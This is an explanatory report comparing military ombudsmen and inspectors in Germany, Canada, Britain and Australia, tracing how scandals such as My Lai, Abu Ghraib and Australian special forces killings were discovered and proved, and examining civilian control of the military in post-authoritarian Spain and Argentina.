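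The commissioner's staff register the complaint and ask for an explanation from the battalion, which must give the request priority. The complainant's superiors investigate first. The rules bar the sergeant from leading the investigation, but an officer who would prefer to avoid a scandal may still lead it. The head of the unit must sign the answer and enclose interview records and any disciplinary orders, so the staff can check the conclusion against the evidence. If they doubt the conclusion, they can ask for more files, question witnesses or send the case to prosecutors. The commissioner normally closes the case with a letter.

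If soldiers in other battalions make similar complaints, the commissioner can describe the problem in the annual report to the Bundestag. The private's complaint may take up two lines of the report, without her name. The report goes to the defense committee unless a party group or 5 percent of members ask to put it on the full chamber's agenda.

### Germany's Parliamentary Commissioner

Under Article 45b of its constitution, Germany must have a commissioner who protects soldiers' fundamental rights and helps the Bundestag control the armed forces. The Bundestag elects the commissioner for a five-year term by secret ballot, without debate. A majority of its members can dismiss the commissioner if the defense committee requests it. The commissioner's staff and budget are part of the Bundestag's, so the defense ministry cannot punish the office by cutting either.

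The current commissioner, Henning Otte, took office in June 2025 after 20 years on the defense committee. He belongs to the chancellor's party, and his recent predecessors also came from governing parties, as expected when a parliamentary majority chooses the commissioner. This is a weakness in an office that has to criticize the government's defense ministry, although election by the Bundestag is better than appointment by the minister.

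The commissioner can visit any unit or headquarters without warning, but staff must announce their own visits. The commissioner can also demand information and files from the minister and everyone below. Only the minister or the minister's permanent deputy can refuse a visit or request, and only for compelling reasons of secrecy. Whoever refuses must defend the decision before the defense committee. The commissioner cannot give orders and can only ask the responsible office to settle a matter. The commissioner also may not pursue a case that the defense committee has taken up.

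The Parliamentary Commissioner for the Armed Forces' *Annual Report 2025 (67th Report)* (2026) records 4,254 new cases, the most since 2016. Of these, 2,819 were personal petitions, 14 percent more than in 2024, and 913 were incidents the forces must report. The rest came from visits, press reports and other sources, including 87 anonymous petitions the office cannot legally process. Most complaints were about careers, pay and paperwork, but 370 cases involved sexual offenses.

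Otte found slow personnel offices, dilapidated barracks and a top-heavy command structure. He also wrote that underfunding was no longer an excuse, since the Bundestag had loosened its borrowing limits for defense. His main concern was troop numbers. Germany had about 183,000 active soldiers in 2025 and wants 260,000 by the mid-2030s, and Otte called a return to conscription the logical next step if too few people volunteer. Conscription is politically disputed, so taking this position could make the commissioner look less neutral to soldiers who disagree.

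One complaint in the report led to a change in the law. Soldiers who leave after at least four years of temporary service receive an allowance while they look for civilian work. One former soldier complained that the government had reduced his allowance because he had taken a job in the private sector, which would not have happened if he had joined the civil service. Lawmakers had meant to abolish such reductions from January 2025 but had worded the law badly. The ministry ordered full payment to everyone affected, backdated to January 1, and the government corrected the text in the next military service act.

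### Canada, Britain and Australia

Canada's ombudsman has the weakest legal protection. The office dates from 1998, after Canadian soldiers tortured and killed a teenager in Somalia. A commission of inquiry had recommended a civilian inspector general who would report to Parliament, but the defense department rejected this, and the minister instead created an ombudsman by directive. The directives were meant to run for a six-month trial before Parliament put the office into law, but talks on the law broke down in 2001.

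The DND/CAF Ombudsman's *Independent civilian oversight*, a 2021 position paper, calls for a statute to establish the office because the directives it operates under can be changed or revoked at any time. The department controls the office's financial and staffing powers, and the office must wait after giving the minister a report before publishing it. The paper also alleges a pattern of reprisals against the office.

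The risk of having an ombudsman report to a minister became clear in 2018, when Gary Walbourne, then ombudsman, tried to show Defense Minister Harjit Sajjan evidence of alleged sexual misconduct by General Jonathan Vance, the head of the armed forces. Sajjan refused to look at it, and later said that a politician should not get involved in an investigation. That principle is reasonable, but Sajjan's refusal left Walbourne with nowhere else to report. His successor, Gregory Lick, asked a parliamentary committee what an ombudsman should do when the minister "is the source of the problem or refuses to listen", according to a transcript on openparliament.ca. Walbourne had told the same committee in 2014 that the office could manage without a statute, but [he changed his mind](openparliament.ca).

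Mario Baril, the current ombudsman, sees less of a problem. He told members of Parliament that he has never had to reveal a complainant's name and that impartiality is non-negotiable whoever he reports to, according to openparliament.ca. His integrity may protect the office now, but it does not bind his successor or a future minister. A retired Supreme Court judge recommended an independent review of the office in 2021. Baril and the minister agreed on one in the DND/CAF Ombudsman's *Letter to MND* (2025), and the reviewer will report to the minister.

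Britain has moved toward the German model. Its Armed Forces Commissioner Act became law in September 2025, and an interim commissioner, Polly Miller-Perkins, took over from the Service Complaints Ombudsman in April 2026. The ombudsman had mainly checked how the services handled complaints. According to a government statement published by the UK Parliament, the commissioner can also investigate general welfare problems, such as poor housing or equipment, and enter defense sites.

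The Defence Committee's *Pre-Appointment Hearing* (2026) endorsed Miller-Perkins for one year only, despite concern about her recent service in the Royal Air Force reserve. The government promised an open competition for the permanent post. In a July presentation, the Armed Forces Commissioner (2026) listed building trust, overseeing complaints and identifying welfare risks as early priorities, so it is too soon to judge results.

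Australia's new Defence and Veterans' Service Commission has the strongest powers to gather evidence but does not handle individual complaints, which go to a separate Defence Force Ombudsman and other agencies. A permanent overseer was the most important recommendation made in 2024 by a royal commission on suicide among soldiers and veterans, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *Defence and Veterans' Service Commissioner Bill passes Parliament* (2026). The new commission opened in September 2025 and received its own statute on June 1, 2026. Penny McKay began a five-year term as commissioner the same day, according to the commission's *Inaugural Commissioner Appointed*.

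The Australian Parliamentary Library's *Defence and Veterans' Service Commissioner Bill 2025 [and related Bill]* explains that the law lets the commissioner summon witnesses in a special inquiry. Witnesses who refuse to answer without a reasonable excuse face up to two years in prison. Nobody who has served in the armed forces in the previous five years can hold the post. The minister can require an inquiry but cannot direct how the commissioner conducts it. The commissioner must finish two inquiries into whether the government has carried out the royal commission's recommendations, the first by December 2027 and the second by December 2030.

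| | Germany | Canada | Britain | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints | Bundestag | Cabinet | Government, after a parliamentary hearing | Governor-general, on the government's advice |
| Who can dismiss | Bundestag | Cabinet | Government | Governor-general, on the government's advice |
| Right of entry | Any unit, unannounced | Only under the minister's directives | Defense sites | Federal premises, in special inquiries |
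| Own-initiative inquiries | Yes, unless the defense committee has taken up the matter | Yes, after telling the minister | Yes | Yes |
| Binding power | None | None | Can make the services accept a complaint they rejected | Can compel evidence but not reform |
| Reports to | Bundestag | Defense minister | Parliament | Minister and Parliament |

### Is an ombudsman only a complaints desk?

A military ombudsman who cannot order commanders to act may seem to do little more than receive complaints. Canadian figures partly support this criticism. In the year to March 2025, the ombudsman received 2,565 requests and closed 131 cases after investigation. The office made 64 recommendations in individual cases, and the department and forces accepted and carried out all of them. But 28 of these only asked the responsible authority to consider a matter further, which is easy to accept.

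Recommendations for system-wide changes have had less success. In 2016 the office called for fairer treatment of injured reservists, and a decade later Baril found the same inequities unresolved. In January 2025 it asked the minister to improve care for language and cultural advisers who had served with Canadian troops in Afghanistan. The minister had not accepted this recommendation by the end of March, though only two months had passed.

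Germany's record is also mixed. The commissioner's statistics count cases and subjects but not the share of recommendations that the ministry carries out, so the case of the former soldier's allowance doesn't show how often complaints succeed. That case was also unusually easy, because the government agreed that the law contained a mistake. The Blücher Barracks in Berlin has needed a new mess hall since 2008. A temporary one opened in September 2025, and soldiers may have to wait until 2030 for the permanent one. German soldiers stationed in Lithuania wanted an advance on their pay to cover rent deposits, but the interior ministry refused, and a defense ombudsman has little influence over that ministry.

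Still, a complaints desk cannot inspect a barracks unannounced or make a minister explain a refusal to parliament, and it does not supply the opposition with evidence. In May 2026, Salihović, Becker and colleagues used Otte's count of 333 incidents of extremism to question the government about the far right in the forces (*Rechtsextreme Vorfälle in der Bundeswehr 2025*). It is still up to ministers, prosecutors and parliament to act on such evidence.

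Binding power would also have drawbacks. If an ombudsman could overrule a commander on leave or postings, soldiers would have two chains of command. Senior Canadian officers shelved a plan for an ombudsman in 1997 because they feared this loss of authority. Their fear was exaggerated for an official who can only recommend, but it would be reasonable for one who could give orders. Australia's law offers a better compromise, letting the government reject recommendations but requiring it to do so in public. When a report that the commissioner has sent to the minister reaches Parliament, the government must answer within about three months. If an agency does not satisfactorily account for its actions, the commissioner can take the matter to the prime minister and have the details presented to Parliament.

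### Fear of reprisal

German law forbids superiors to reprimand or penalize soldiers for petitioning the commissioner, and a superior who uses threats to stop a petition can face criminal charges. Harming someone for helping Australia's commissioner can lead to a year in prison. These rules are valuable, but American experience suggests such rules are hard to enforce, and they do not show that soldiers feel safe.

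German soldiers and their families sent the commissioner 18 petitions per thousand active soldiers in 2016, 12.8 in 2022 and 15.4 in 2025. The rise since 2022 could mean that conditions have worsened or that soldiers trust the office more. The ban on anonymous petitions makes it harder to tell which, because the most frightened soldiers may never write. There is a case for the ban, since staff cannot ask an unknown complainant further questions and an accused sergeant deserves a fair chance to reply. But the commissioner can investigate on his own initiative, so an anonymous letter with checkable details could at least prompt a visit.

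Surveys give a better idea of what ombudsmen miss. In the British forces' yearly attitude survey, most people who say they were bullied or harassed also say they made no formal complaint, often because they expected nothing to happen or feared for their careers. Germany's defense ministry has commissioned the armed forces' own research center to study unreported sexual misconduct. Otte welcomed the study in an interview with Königseder in *Wehrbeauftragter Otte*. Such a study can estimate how many victims stay silent. To find out whether complaining is safe, researchers would also have to compare the promotions and postings of soldiers who complained, over time, with those of similar soldiers who did not.

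## How major military scandals came to light

The exposure of some of the worst military crimes began as an ombudsman's cases do, with one person complaining to a superior. Exposing such crimes involves three separate jobs: discovering the wrongdoing, which here means noticing it and reporting it outside the group responsible; publicizing it; and proving it to a standard that a court or government will accept. Journalists often get credit for all three, but official investigators usually prove the wrongdoing.

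### My Lai, 1968

On March 16, 1968, American soldiers killed hundreds of unarmed villagers in and around My Lai, a hamlet in South Vietnam. Hugh Thompson, a helicopter pilot, saw the killing from the air and landed several times to help the villagers. He reported the killing to his commander around midday, and other aircrew confirmed his account. Digital History's *Summary of Peers Report*, which gives the findings of a later Army inquiry, describes how officers handled his complaint.

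A milder version reached the division commander, Major General Samuel Koster, about a day later. Koster had already heard that 20 to 28 civilians had died, and had cancelled an order to send soldiers back to count the bodies. He told Colonel Oran Henderson to investigate, although Henderson commanded the brigade whose troops were accused. Henderson gathered 30 to 40 of the soldiers, praised their performance and asked them as a group whether they had seen any atrocities. By his own account, they said no. He reported that 20 civilians had died by accident.

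In April a South Vietnamese district chief passed on an allegation that Americans had killed more than 400 people in one hamlet and 90 in another. Henderson dismissed this as communist propaganda in a two-page report that did not mention Thompson. According to the inquiry's findings, published by Famous Trials, South Vietnamese officials discreetly tried to tell American commanders how serious the killings were but got no helpful response. The company's commander advised one soldier not to write to his congressman, and an Army photographer kept his pictures of the killings to himself. The inquiry judged that the generals probably believed they were concealing a much smaller incident. If so, their failure to investigate closely contributed to the cover-up.

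The complaint about My Lai that finally got results came from Ronald Ridenhour, who had served in Vietnam and heard about the killings from other soldiers but had not been there himself. After leaving the Army, he wrote to the secretary of defense and sent copies to about 30 other officials and members of Congress. The Library of Congress' *Report of the Department of the Army Review of the Preliminary Investigations* dates the letter March 29, 1969. Colonel William Wilson, who checked Ridenhour's claims for the Army, recalled in *American Heritage* that he had hoped Ridenhour would turn out to be crazy. Wilson got a roster of the company and began tracing its members.

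The Army charged Lieutenant William Calley with murder in September 1969 but told the public very little. Seymour Hersh, then a freelance reporter, heard about the case, found Calley and published the story that November, 20 months after the My Lai killings. A Cleveland newspaper printed photographs of the victims a week later. The same month, according to the Library of Congress' *Peers Inquiry*, the Army's leaders told Lieutenant General William Peers to examine the original investigations.

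Peers found that people at every level from company to division had suppressed information. American witnesses' testimony indicated that at least 175 to 200 people died in My Lai itself, and Army criminal investigators thought the total for the area might exceed 400. The Army charged 14 officers over the cover-up but tried only Henderson, who was acquitted. A separate court-martial convicted Calley of murdering at least 22 people. Calley, the only soldier convicted, served about three and a half years, mostly under house arrest.

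Without Ridenhour's letters, the Army would probably not have brought the murder charge that led Hersh to the story. But the Army's leaders appointed Peers only after Hersh's articles appeared, so publicity seems to have helped extend the investigation from the killings to the cover-up.

### Abu Ghraib, 2003–04

Between October and December 2003, American military police beat, stripped and sexually humiliated prisoners at Abu Ghraib, near Baghdad, and photographed one another doing it. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which visits wartime prisoners and reports confidentially to the governments that hold them, found naked prisoners in dark cells there in October. It complained to American officers, who did little about it.

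The Army had also sent a team led by Major General Donald Ryder, its senior military police officer, to assess prisons across Iraq from October 13 to November 6. The team reported that no military police units were purposely using improper practices. In *Article 15-6 Investigation of the 800th Military Police Brigade*, Taguba praised most of Ryder's work but noted that many of the abuses had happened during or close to Ryder's visit. Ryder's team was studying training, medical care and record-keeping throughout the country, and could easily miss what guards did at night in one cellblock.

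In January 2004 Specialist Joseph Darby, who served in the same company as the guards, gave a disc of the photographs to Army criminal investigators, who acted quickly. Within a week the American commander in Iraq had asked for a wider inquiry, and on March 9 Major General Antonio Taguba submitted a secret report that described "sadistic, blatant, and wanton criminal abuses". Nobody could plausibly deny Darby's photographs, whereas Henderson could ignore Thompson, who had offered only his own word and that of other aircrew.

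The public still knew almost nothing beyond a very short press release, issued by the military in January, about abuse at a prison it did not name. CBS broadcast some of the photographs on April 28, after delaying for two weeks at the Pentagon's request. Soon afterward, the Los Angeles Times published parts of Taguba's report in *Excerpts From Prison Inquiry*.

By the time CBS publicized the abuse, the Army had therefore largely proved it, and six soldiers faced charges. Courts-martial eventually convicted eleven soldiers, none above the rank of staff sergeant. The Army Inspector General's *Alleged Improprieties by BG Janis Karpinski* upheld an allegation of dereliction of duty against the brigade's commander but rejected two others, and President George W. Bush demoted her to colonel. The broadcast mattered most for what followed, as Congress held hearings, the Pentagon began several broader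 inquiries, and in 2005 Congress banned cruel treatment of any prisoner in American custody.

### Australian special forces in Afghanistan

The Inspector-General of the Australian Defence Force (IGADF) works outside the chain of command. The IGADF's *Afghanistan Inquiry Report* (2020) found credible information that Australian special forces had unlawfully killed 39 people, most of them prisoners, in 23 incidents, almost all between 2009 and 2013. Some patrol commanders, who were only corporals or sergeants, ordered junior soldiers to shoot a prisoner as their first kill. Patrols placed weapons or radios beside bodies before photographing them, to make the dead look like fighters.

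The army investigated complaints at the time, but its investigators tended to assume that Afghans who complained were spreading insurgent propaganda or wanted compensation. They often looked for evidence to refute a complaint, and few had the skills for a murder inquiry. Officers usually watched raids from a distance and relied on the patrol's account. Staff then wrote reports in standard phrases that showed compliance with the rules on using force. As a result, senior headquarters trusted unreliable reports and investigations.

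According to the Australian Department of Defence, Major General Jeff Sengelman, who led special operations, learned of serious rumors in late 2015. He had commissioned a sociologist, Samantha Crompvoets, to study the command's culture, and insiders told her what they had heard. According to Lawfare, a website on national security law, her January 2016 report included stories of contests over body counts, "sanctioned massacres" and cover-ups. Insiders probably found Crompvoets easier to talk to than an officer because she could not charge or demote anyone.

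Sengelman took the matter to the head of the army, who asked the inspector-general in March 2016 to investigate. Paul Brereton, a judge and reserve general, spent more than four years on the inquiry and interviewed 423 witnesses, some of them repeatedly. When his staff questioned them, some soldiers used their training in resisting interrogation. Brereton could compel answers, but prosecutors could not use a witness's answers, or evidence found through them, against that witness. The inspector-general thought the inquiry was unlikely to have broken the silence without this immunity. Because of it, some people who took part in the killings may never face trial.

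In July 2017 the Australian Broadcasting Corporation (ABC) released the "Afghan Files", based on hundreds of pages of leaked documents. These and other reports aired rumors of unlawful conduct years before the official findings (Australian Defence Magazine, 2020). In March 2020 the ABC broadcast helmet-camera footage of a soldier shooting an Afghan man who lay in a field. Police charged the soldier, Oliver Schulz, with murder three years later. Brereton's inquiry began before the Afghan Files appeared, so the press did not cause it, but the coverage would have made it hard for the government to bury his findings.

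Brereton recommended that police investigate 19 people. His standard of "credible information" was closer to reasonable suspicion than to proof, so the courts still had to decide who was guilty. Newspapers met a higher standard in one case, when Ben Roberts-Smith, a highly decorated former soldier, sued them for accusing him of war crimes. In 2023 a judge found it substantially true, on the balance of probabilities, that he had been involved in the murders of four unarmed Afghans. He denies this, and the civil finding is not a criminal conviction.

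A later complaint alleged that Brereton's inquiry had misused its power to compel testimony and had harmed witnesses psychologically. A review summarized by IGADF (2026) rejected the complaint, but the review carries less weight because the inspector-general's own office ordered it.

### Five other cases

In March 1993 Canadian peacekeepers in Somalia tortured and killed Shidane Arone, a 16-year-old. Other soldiers in the camp heard his screams. The army arrested a suspect within days, and a visiting reporter from a small Ontario newspaper helped make the case public about two weeks after the killing. After an earlier shooting in which one Somali man died, Major Barry Armstrong, an army surgeon, concluded that somebody had shot the man at close range as he lay wounded, but military police did not investigate until after Arone's death. The government disbanded the soldiers' regiment in 1995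 and set up a public inquiry, which it cut short in 1997. The affair also led to the creation of Canada's military ombudsman.

Leonard Francis, a contractor known as "Fat Leonard", supplied US Navy ships in Asian ports. He bribed officers with cash, travel and prostitutes to steer ships to ports where he could overcharge the Navy. Navy staff complained about his bills for years, and the Navy's criminal investigators opened and dropped more than two dozen inquiries. One of their agents was selling him their files. Other investigators eventually planted false reports that the case was closed, then arrested Francis in San Diego in September 2013. A judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison in 2024.

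Members of Britain's Special Air Service (SAS) are accused of executing Afghan men and boys during raids between 2010 and 2013. Dawn's *Ex-officer tells inquiry UK military committed ‘war crimes’ in Afghanistan* describes a senior officer who grew suspicious in 2011 of the number of detainees dying. According to *SAS troops accused of war crimes not referred to police*, a former chief of staff believed headquarters had kept such concerns from military police partly to protect operations and morale. Military police opened an investigation, Operation Northmoor, in 2014. Forces News' *Alleged SAS executions and claims of a cover-up* reports that the investigation examined 675 allegations of many kinds and closed in 2019 without referring anyone for prosecution.

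In 2022 the BBC reported 54 suspicious killings by one SAS unit in six months. The Afghanistan Analysts Network's *Who Dares, Kills?* (2025) argues that victims' lawyers, whistleblowers and journalists together forced the government to announce a public inquiry that December. A retired police chief hired by the inquiry found that Northmoor, a Royal Military Police investigation, was badly led and short of resources (Independent Inquiry relating to Afghanistan, *Independent Report finds serious failings in Royal Military Police investigation*). In September 2026 the defense ministry admitted a "regrettable failure" after 97 million files were found (Overton, 2026, *MoD admits 'regrettable failure' after 97 million files found*). In October a military police investigator accused senior officers of obstruction (Overton, 2026, *Military police investigator accuses senior officers of obstructing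 SAS murder inquiry*). Most of the SAS soldiers whom investigators approached refused to answer questions, according to Overton (2026, *Most SAS soldiers refused to answer questions over alleged unlawful killings*). The inquiry is still hearing evidence, and no court has found the killings unlawful.

On August 29, 2021, an American drone strike in Kabul killed an aid worker, Zemari Ahmadi, and nine members of his family, seven of them children. Military analysts saw signs of civilian deaths within hours, but the chairman of the Joint Chiefs called the strike "righteous". The family told reporters what had happened, and on September 10 the *New York Times* used security-camera footage to show that the military had probably mistaken water containers for explosives. The Pentagon admitted its mistake a week later. An Air Force inspector general found errors but no violation of law, and nobody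 was punished.

On September 2, 2025, American forces struck a boat in the Caribbean that they said was carrying drugs. Two people survived and clung to the wreckage until a second strike killed them. President Trump published video of the first strike that day but not of the second. Eight days later, The Intercept, an investigative news site, reported that American forces had killed survivors. After the *Washington Post* published a fuller account in November, the White House confirmed the second strike.

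Nobody has settled whether the second strike was lawful. Admiral Frank Bradley took legal advice before ordering it, according to *U.S. Military Killed Boat Strike Survivors for Not Surrendering Correctly* (Turse, 2025). American Oversight, a group that campaigns for open government, sued for the records (American Oversight). U.S. strikes on alleged drug boats had killed at least 208 people by June 2026, according to *U.S. strike on an alleged drug boat kills 1, leaves 2 survivors* (Associated Press, 2026). The Pentagon told Congress in a report that summer that none of the dead were civilians. Government officials quoted in *Total Whitewash* (Turse, 2026) ridiculed that claim.

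### Who discovered, publicized and proved each case

In this table, the delay runs from the first known wrongdoing to the first substantial public report.

| Case | Who knew early | First official response | Made public by | Delay | Main proof | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| My Lai | Thompson, then Ridenhour | Sham investigation | Hersh | 20 months | Army criminal investigators; Peers | One conviction |
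| Somalia | Soldiers in the camp; Armstrong | Quick arrest, but slow on the earlier shooting | Newspaper reporter | About 2 weeks | Military police; public inquiry | Regiment disbanded |
| Abu Ghraib | Red Cross; Darby | Little for the Red Cross, fast for Darby | CBS | About 6 months | Army criminal investigators; Taguba | Eleven convictions |
| "Fat Leonard" | Navy staff | Dropped investigations | Federal prosecutors | At least 7 years | Criminal investigators | 15 years in prison for Francis |
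| Australia | Special forces soldiers | Weak field inquiries | ABC | About 8 years | Brereton, to a limited standard | First murder charge in 2023 |
| Britain | Officers at headquarters | No referral to military police | Newspapers, then BBC | 6 to 11 years | None yet | Public inquiry |
| Kabul | Analysts; victims' family | Defended the strike | *New York Times* | 12 days | *New York Times*; Pentagon confirmed | No punishment |
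| Boat strike | Officers watching the video | Published only the first strike | The Intercept | 8 days | Second strike confirmed, legality disputed | Strikes continued |

Insiders made the decisive discovery in six of the eight cases. The exceptions are Kabul, where journalists worked from the family's account, and "Fat Leonard", where criminal investigators uncovered the bribes behind the suspicious bills. Journalists publicized seven cases and prosecutors one. Criminal investigators provided most of the proof in four cases, a special inquiry in one and journalists in one. The main question remains unresolved in the other two.

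Routine inspections and legislatures score zero in all three counts, though this depends partly on how cases are classified. The Red Cross, whose visits were a kind of routine inspection, found abuse at Abu Ghraib before Darby reported it, but its confidential warnings did not stop the abuse. Legislators also did more than the zero reflects. Ridenhour's letters were harder to ignore because members of Congress had copies, and in 2025 Congress withheld part of Hegseth's travel budget to get the unedited boat-strike videos.

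Pictures mattered in at least five of the eight cases. Brereton thought official helmet cameras might do more than any other measure to show that special forces were using force lawfully. But a recording is of limited use if the people under suspicion decide who may watch it, as the boat strike shows.

### How firms detect fraud

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) regularly surveys its members about frauds they have investigated. Its *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases of people defrauding their own employers. Tips led to the discovery of 43 percent of these cases. Internal audit and management review were the next most common means of detection, and the three together accounted for just over 70 percent. No other method accounted for more than 5 percent.

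Employees supplied 55 percent of the tips about fraud, and their tips led to roughly 24 percent of all discoveries. About a third of tips came from outsiders such as customers and suppliers. Whistleblowers who did not use a formal channel most often told their direct supervisor, in 32 percent of cases. After a fraud was discovered, someone alerted management in 64 percent of cases, law enforcement in 27 percent and the media in 1 percent.

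The survey suggests that people who see wrongdoing are the best source on it, but routine checks catch wrongdoing much more often in firms than they did in the eight military cases. One reason is that a firm is usually the victim of the fraud and gets money back by catching the thief, whereas an army gains little in the short run by exposing murder by its own troops. Fraud also leaves traces in accounts that auditors already examine, while the shooting of a prisoner does not. And managers have good reason to listen to customers and suppliers, while officers repeatedly dismissed Vietnamese and Afghan complainants as enemy propagandists.

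These advantages shrink when an owner or executive commits the fraud. Such frauds had a median loss of $475,000, compared with $50,000 for those by ordinary employees, perhaps partly because few people can check an executive. Of the eight military cases, "Fat Leonard" is the closest to ordinary fraud and the only one that prosecutors, rather than journalists, made public.

### Do insiders and reporters find what oversight bodies miss?

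The eight cases suggest that they do, but famous scandals are a biased sample because cases that officials catch early seldom become famous. In May 2003, soldiers at Camp Bucca, another American prison in Iraq, reported that four military police had beaten prisoners. Criminal investigators confirmed it, and the Army charged all four. They came from the battalion whose guards tormented prisoners at Abu Ghraib that autumn. Few people remember Camp Bucca because the official channel dealt with the four men, but Taguba found no evidence that their commanders then did anything to stop other soldiers from doing the same.

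A fair test would be to take a random sample of the misconduct that military investigators have confirmed, including cases the public never heard about, and record who discovered each one. Insiders would probably still account for many of the discoveries, as they do in the fraud survey, but reporters would surely account for a smaller share than they do among major scandals.

Insiders often speak when they think an oversight body will act, so it is also misleading to contrast the two. Darby went to criminal investigators rather than to a newspaper. Australian soldiers who had kept silent for years talked to Brereton once they had immunity. *British Troops Dropped Prisoners From Forklift ‘For Fun’, Afghanistan Inquiry Hears* (Sandler Clarke, 2026) reports that two people came forward in Britain after the judge leading the inquiry appealed for witnesses. ACFE found that organizations with formal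 reporting channels detected fraud after a median of 11 months, compared with 17 months elsewhere, though organizations with such channels may simply be better run.

Inspectors on a general tour are unlikely to discover deliberate violence that a unit is hiding, and an investigation run by the accused unit's own commander is of very little use. Reporters matter most after the discovery, when leaders might otherwise pursue only a few low-ranking culprits or do nothing.

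### What happened to the people who spoke

Thompson received death threats. Mendel Rivers, who chaired the House Armed Services Committee, said Thompson was the one who deserved punishment, because he had told his crew to fire on American soldiers if they kept shooting villagers. In 1998, 30 years after the massacre, the Army gave Thompson a medal for heroism. Ridenhour became an investigative reporter.

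Darby had asked investigators to keep his name secret, but in May 2004, while he was still serving in Iraq, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld thanked him by name at a televised Senate hearing. Some people in his hometown treated him as a traitor. The Army had to protect him and his wife, and the couple never moved back. Sergeant Samuel Provance, an intelligence analyst at Abu Ghraib who spoke to reporters against orders, lost his security clearance and was demoted. Taguba later said that a senior general had told him to retire.

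Australian officers who tried to regain control of the patrols were ostracized, and their superiors often did not support them. David McBride, the military lawyer who leaked the Afghan Files, was sentenced to five years and eight months in prison in May 2024, before any soldier had stood trial for the killings. Critics of the special forces treat him as a hero, though he leaked the documents partly because he thought commanders were investigating soldiers too aggressively.

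McBride and Provance went to the press, and the authorities punished both. Darby went to investigators and kept his career for a while, but publicity forced him from his home. Brereton's inquiry gave witnesses better protection by making it an offense to publish their names, but members of a small regiment could still guess who had talked.

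## Building civilian oversight after authoritarian rule

The Australian, British and American inquiries took place in countries where officers accept, at least in principle, that an elected government may investigate them. A government that has just replaced a dictatorship cannot assume that its officers accept this. It has a mandate from voters, but officers hold the files and nearly all the expertise. They may also have an informal veto, because they could seize power again.

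General Francisco Franco ruled Spain from the end of the civil war in 1939 until he died in 1975. Bruneau (2000) explains in *Spanish Case Study* that it was risky under Franco for civilians even to show an interest in defense. Franco controlled the army, navy and air force personally, so his death left the government with no legal means of directing them.

Narcís Serra was Spain's defense minister from 1982 to 1991. His *Controlling the Armed Forces in Democratic Transitions* (2002) ranks five positions that armies take after losing power by how much independence officers claim. In the most independent position, officers see themselves as guardians of the nation, above politics and parties. In the second, the army vetoes particular policies, and in the third it only keeps civilians out of its own organization. In the fourth, it formally accepts civilian supremacy but disobeys some orders,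 and in the fifth it obeys civilian authority.

### Does the order of reform matter?

The usual advice is to end the military's political privileges first, then set up a civilian ministry, take control of promotions and budgets, and finally build expertise in the legislature. Serra divides the process into two stages. In the first, the government removes the army from politics by passing laws that define who commands, making the generals' decision-making bodies advisory, and taking the police and intelligence services away from officers. In the second, it appoints a civilian minister, gives the legislature control of the defense budget, limits military courts to military matters, and removes officers from state companies.

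*Civil-Military Relations* (Bruneau and Croissant, 2019) argues that the order of reforms matters because early choices become hard to reverse. A government that lets generals design the new ministry may have to live with the result for decades. But a poor start can be corrected, as when Spain passed a bad law on military command in 1980 and fixed it four years later.

Reforms should probably start with building civilian expertise in defense, because it takes longest to acquire. A parliament can abolish a general's cabinet seat much faster than it can train someone to question the general's budget. Serra calls the shortage of politicians and academics who understand defense one of the greatest obstacles to civilian control in Latin America.

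### Spain under Narcís Serra

Spain began developing civilian expertise in defense early. In the late 1970s a small group of academics, politicians and officials, nicknamed the Sanhedrin, taught themselves about defense from books, short courses and conversations with officers. To keep the army patient, the cabinet agreed in January 1977 to raise the defense budget by 31 percent a year, after a total rise of only 20 percent from 1971 to 1976. The government created a defense ministry that July, though the ministry did very little at first.

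On February 23, 1981, armed Civil Guards seized Spain's parliament with the cabinet inside, and army units in several regions mobilized to support them. The coup collapsed after King Juan Carlos opposed it. Officers planned another coup for October 27, 1982, the day before an election that the Socialists won.

Serra, until then the mayor of Barcelona, became defense minister in the new government. According to Navajas Zubeldia's *El fin del «problema militar»* (2011), the Socialists had no detailed military policy beyond preventing another coup. Serra moved slowly and spoke of "modernization" rather than "reform", a word that irritated officers. He kept some of his predecessor's military aides and avoided officers known as democratic activists, as Navajas Zubeldia describes in *«No más golpes de Estado»*, because he wanted professional support rather than political allies.

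Under the 1980 law, one chain of command ended with the joint chiefs and another with the defense minister. The decisive change came in January 1984, when a new law put the prime minister and defense minister clearly in charge and made the joint chiefs advisers. Serra replaced the top commanders that month, and again in 1986 and 1989.

He combined rewards with cuts. In June 1984 the government raised military pay by 15.5 percent for sergeants and by up to 33.2 percent for the most senior generals. It then set out to reduce the number of officers and sergeants from 66,505 to 58,223. Those who volunteered to leave kept their pay and could receive a promotion. New laws in 1985 restricted military courts to military matters and separated the roles of judge and commander.

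Serra also refused to let the army join the fight against the Basque separatist group ETA, which was killing officers to provoke the army into politics. Part of the army wanted to join, but the government left the fight to the police.

Spain deserves its reputation, but other countries would find its example hard to copy. The failed coup had removed much of the internal opposition, and Serra had nine years in the job. NATO, which Spain had joined in May 1982, gave civilians practical training and showed officers that the most capable armies obey civilians. The result is also incomplete. In 2019 Pion-Berlin and colleagues included Spain among five democracies with unexpected deficiencies in civilian control. The Arab Reform Initiative's *The democratic consolidation of the military administration* argues that the dictatorship still affects relations between Spaniards and their army.

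### Argentina's long delay

Argentina's armed forces were far weaker than Spain's when they gave up power in 1983. They had lost the Falklands War to Britain, ruined the economy and killed thousands of Argentines. In 1985 a civilian court convicted five former junta members and sentenced two of them, a former army chief and a former navy chief, to life in prison. Officers who feared prosecution led several uprisings between 1987 and 1990. Congress limited the trials, and President Carlos Menem pardoned the junta leaders, but loyal troops crushed the last uprising in December 1990.

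Menem then cut back the defense ministry and gave officers a significant presence in several of its offices. *Evolution of the Argentina Ministry of Defense since 1983* (Battaglino and Pion-Berlin, 2022) counts 19 senior civilian offices in 1988 and 11 in 1996. From 1990 to 2005, Argentina produced a single defense policy directive, which the joint chiefs wrote without civilian involvement.

Presidents Néstor Kirchner and Cristina Fernández de Kirchner rebuilt Argentina's defense ministry. It had 23 senior offices by 2008 and 33 by 2020, and in 2021 civilians held every post from director upward. Decrees in 2006 and 2007 put civilians in charge of planning and limited the forces to defending against attacks by other states. If the army asks to send an officer abroad for a course in counterinsurgency, the ministry can refuse because the training would prepare the officer to fight at home.

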